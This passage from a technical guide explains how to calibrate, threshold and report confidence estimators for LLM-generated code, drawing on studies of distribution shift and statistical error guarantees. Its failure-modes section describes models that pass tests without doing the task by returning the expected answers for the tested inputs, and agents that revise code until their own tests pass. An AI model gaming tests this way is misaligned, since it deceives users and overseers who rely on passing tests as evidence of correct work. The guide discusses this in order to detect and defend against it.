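A random test set resembles the training data more than next month's requests will. The builder should therefore hold out the most recent tasks for one test and all of one model's outputs for a second test.

A correction learned on one task can fail badly on another. When Spiess and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on one set of short functions and applied it to another, the skill score fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. When they fitted it on line completion instead and applied it to short functions, skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54.

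The same confidence score can also correspond to different pass rates for different models. In *EET* (2026), which uses stated confidence to stop software agents early, patches scored above 90 passed between 63.6% and 92.6% of the time, depending on the agent and model. The scores rank patches well, since those below 40 passed at most 13.8% of the time. The paper describes the scores as reasonably well calibrated, but those above 90 need rescaling for each model.

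A good AUROC on new data can also mislead. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained predictors on one benchmark and tested them on another. The predictors, which don't run the code, transferred fairly well, but largely by recognizing problems on which the model tends to fail. They had limited ability to rank programs for the same problem. This is another reason to also compute AUROC within tasks.

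### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose it costs *c* to have a person check an output and *d* to accept a wrong one. Accepting an output with confidence *p* has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*d*, so the system should accept when

*p* > 1 − *c*/*d*.

If a missed bug costs ten times as much as a review, and the reviewer always finds the bug, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 90%. The next table applies these costs to 1,000 hypothetical programs. A perfectly calibrated estimator gives a 97% probability of being correct to 300 of them, 89% to 300, 70% to 200 and 30% to 200.

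| Accept if confidence is at least | Coverage | Wrong programs accepted | Error among accepted | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 30% | 9 | 3% | 790 |
| 89% | 60% | 42 | 7% | 820 |
| 70% | 80% | 102 | 13% | 1,220 |
| 0% | 100% | 242 | 24% | 2,420 |

The 90% rule picks the first row, which has the lowest cost. If the estimator had double-counted its evidence and shown 95% for the second group, the system would have accepted that group too, and the number of wrong programs accepted would have risen from 9 to 42.

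The label used to test a confidence estimator must match the decision the estimator will inform. *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed showing developers a program only when 20 sampled programs for the task are similar enough. In the experiment that motivated this proposal, a task counted as passed if at least one of the 20 programs passed. That standard is much easier to meet than the one a developer cares about, which is whether the program shown works.

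A model can also learn to state confidence that suits a threshold. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require several facts and compared three rewards. The first counts only correctness, and the second adds a Brier score. The third, their own, ranks a batch of answers by stated confidence and gives each a weight of about −ln(1 − *u*), where *u* is the answer's position in the ranking from 0 (least confident) to 1. A correct answer gains the weight and a wrong one loses it, so an answer at the 90th percentile gains or loses about 2.3 and one in the middle about 0.7.

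| Reward | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Accuracy of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 66.0% |

The two confidence columns cover only questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the gap. The model with the best ECE was not the best at selection.

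The same study shows how unreliable a threshold can be. On medical exam questions, the researchers chose thresholds on validation data to reach 75% accuracy. The model with the Brier reward reached 81.0% on the validation data but 72.2% on the test questions, while the ranking model reached 78.9% on both. The researchers present the ranking model's result as better error control. But coverage was only 1.4% and 3.0% of the 1,273 test questions, so the test accuracies come from 13 correct answers out of 18 and 30 out of 38. A score of 13 out of 18 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 47% to 90%.

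### Guaranteed error rates

A statistical test can turn a threshold into a guarantee. The builder fixes a list of *G* candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data. For each one, the builder counts the accepted outputs, *n*, and the wrong ones among them, *e*. If the true error rate were at the target α, the chance of seeing *e* or fewer errors would be

P(Binomial(*n*, α) ≤ *e*).

A threshold qualifies if this chance is at most δ/*G*, where δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is false. Dividing by *G* is needed because one of many bad thresholds may look good by luck.

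Strict targets require a lot of data. With δ = 5% and a single candidate, a 5% target requires at least 59 accepted outputs with no errors. With 23 candidates and a 1.5% target, it requires at least 406.

Lee and colleagues used that last setting on maths answers, of which only 4.26% were wrong to begin with. Their combinations of checks qualified on all 15 splits of the data and accepted 76.1% of answers on average, compared with 71.9% for a prompted judge and 66.6% for a step-level verifier. When they also chose the candidate rules afresh on separate data, a rule qualified in only 10 of 20 repetitions. The test assumes that answers are independent, which the correlation of 0.45 contradicts. Counting each problem once gave looser limits on the error rate but did not change the ranking of the methods.

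Guarantees for code have so far used looser targets. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, made labels by fuzzing, which runs a reference solution on many automatically varied inputs and records its outputs as tests. With a target error rate of 30%, their method cut GPT-4o's error rate on the APPS problems from 43.6% to 22.7% by accepting only 33.7% of programs. With exact-match labels, it accepted almost none, because correct programs hardly ever match the reference text.

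Under that guarantee, a program counts as correct if it would pass at least 65% of the fuzzed tests. The 22.7% above uses the usual pass@1 measure, but the rate under the looser definition is nearly the same. Another version of the method averages token probability with the share of fuzzed tests passed. For GPT-3.5 on MBPP, it cut the error rate from 49.6% to 16.3% while accepting 57.6% of programs. But the fuzzed tests come from a reference solution, which nobody has for a new request. A builder would have to replace them with self-generated tests and measure the result again.

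*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses self-generated tests. Its system writes 64 programs and 64 tests, drops tests on which many programs crash or disagree, and groups the programs by behaviour. It refuses the task if no group is large enough. To meet the paper's 20% limit on the chance that three attempts all fail, the system had to refuse 30% of MBPP tasks with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, while a rule based on token probability had to refuse more than 80%.

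Their formula assigns zero risk to a refused task, and the guarantee covers the average risk over all tasks. If a system refuses 30% of tasks, an average risk of 20% allows a risk of up to 29% (0.20 / 0.70) among the tasks it accepts. Jeong and colleagues, like Lee's team, instead bound the error rate among accepted outputs, which is the number a user needs.

All these guarantees assume that new requests resemble the calibration data. Zhou and colleagues also calibrated on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, and they report no significant decline, which holds for three of their four models. For the fourth, Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 73% to 41% with one of their two scores. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) similarly tunes its thresholds on held-out data but claims no guarantee when the questions change.

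### How estimators fail

| Failure | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Near-perfect scores, or a sharp drop after splitting by task | Remove the strongest feature and refit; label a sample with new tests |
| Double counting | Overconfidence where several signals agree | Compare confidence with outcomes for each combination of signals |
| Class imbalance | High accuracy and low ECE, but a skill score near zero | Count how many failures the estimator catches |
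| Drift | Average confidence moves away from the recent success rate | Label a random sample every month |
| Training against the signal | The signal improves but success on hidden tests does not | Re-estimate *t* and *f* for each new model |

Rebalancing the training set can also distort an estimator's confidence. Shahidi and colleagues removed passing patches from their training set until about 70% of the patches were passes, but left the test set at its natural 85%. That is reasonable for a judge that gives verdicts, but an estimator trained this way would learn the wrong base rate, as some of the verifiers in the previous section did. The builder can correct this by multiplying the estimator's odds of a pass by (85/15) / (70/30) = 2.4. A confidence of 70% then becomes 85%, and 50% becomes 71%.

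The last failure in the table is the hardest to prevent. A model can pass tests without doing the task, for example by returning the expected answers for the tested inputs. If training rewards passing, this behaviour can become more common, and a pass becomes weaker evidence. Suppose *t* rises from 0.7 to 0.9 but *f* rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A pass then multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1.5 instead of 3.5. It should raise a probability of 60% to 69%, but an estimator with the old weights would still raise it to 84%.

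Something similar happens within a single run when agents revise code until their own tests pass, as in FeatureArc. Training a model for correctness alone can also make its stated confidence less reliable. After Luo and colleagues trained a model this way on maths, its accuracy on the most confident tenth of its answers to other kinds of questions fell from 54.7% to 46.4%.

The safest defence is to keep some hidden tests out of both training and the estimator's features, so that they can still reveal the change after the other signals have weakened.

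### What to report

Anyone publishing an estimator, or handing one to another team, should include:

- what label 1 means, who or what assigned it, and when
- the label's own error rates, *t* and *f*, with the size of the audit behind them and an interval for each
- the number of tasks, outputs and failures, and how the builder divided them
- which features are available for a new request, and how often each is missing
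- the base rate, Brier score, skill score, AUROC and ECE, before and after rescaling
- AUROC within tasks, if the estimator will choose among attempts
- the same measures for simple baselines, such as output length and the best single feature
- calibration by language, length, and whether the task came with tests
- coverage and error at the chosen threshold, as counts, with intervals that treat outputs for the same task as related
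- the costs behind the threshold
- results on later tasks and on a model that supplied no training data.
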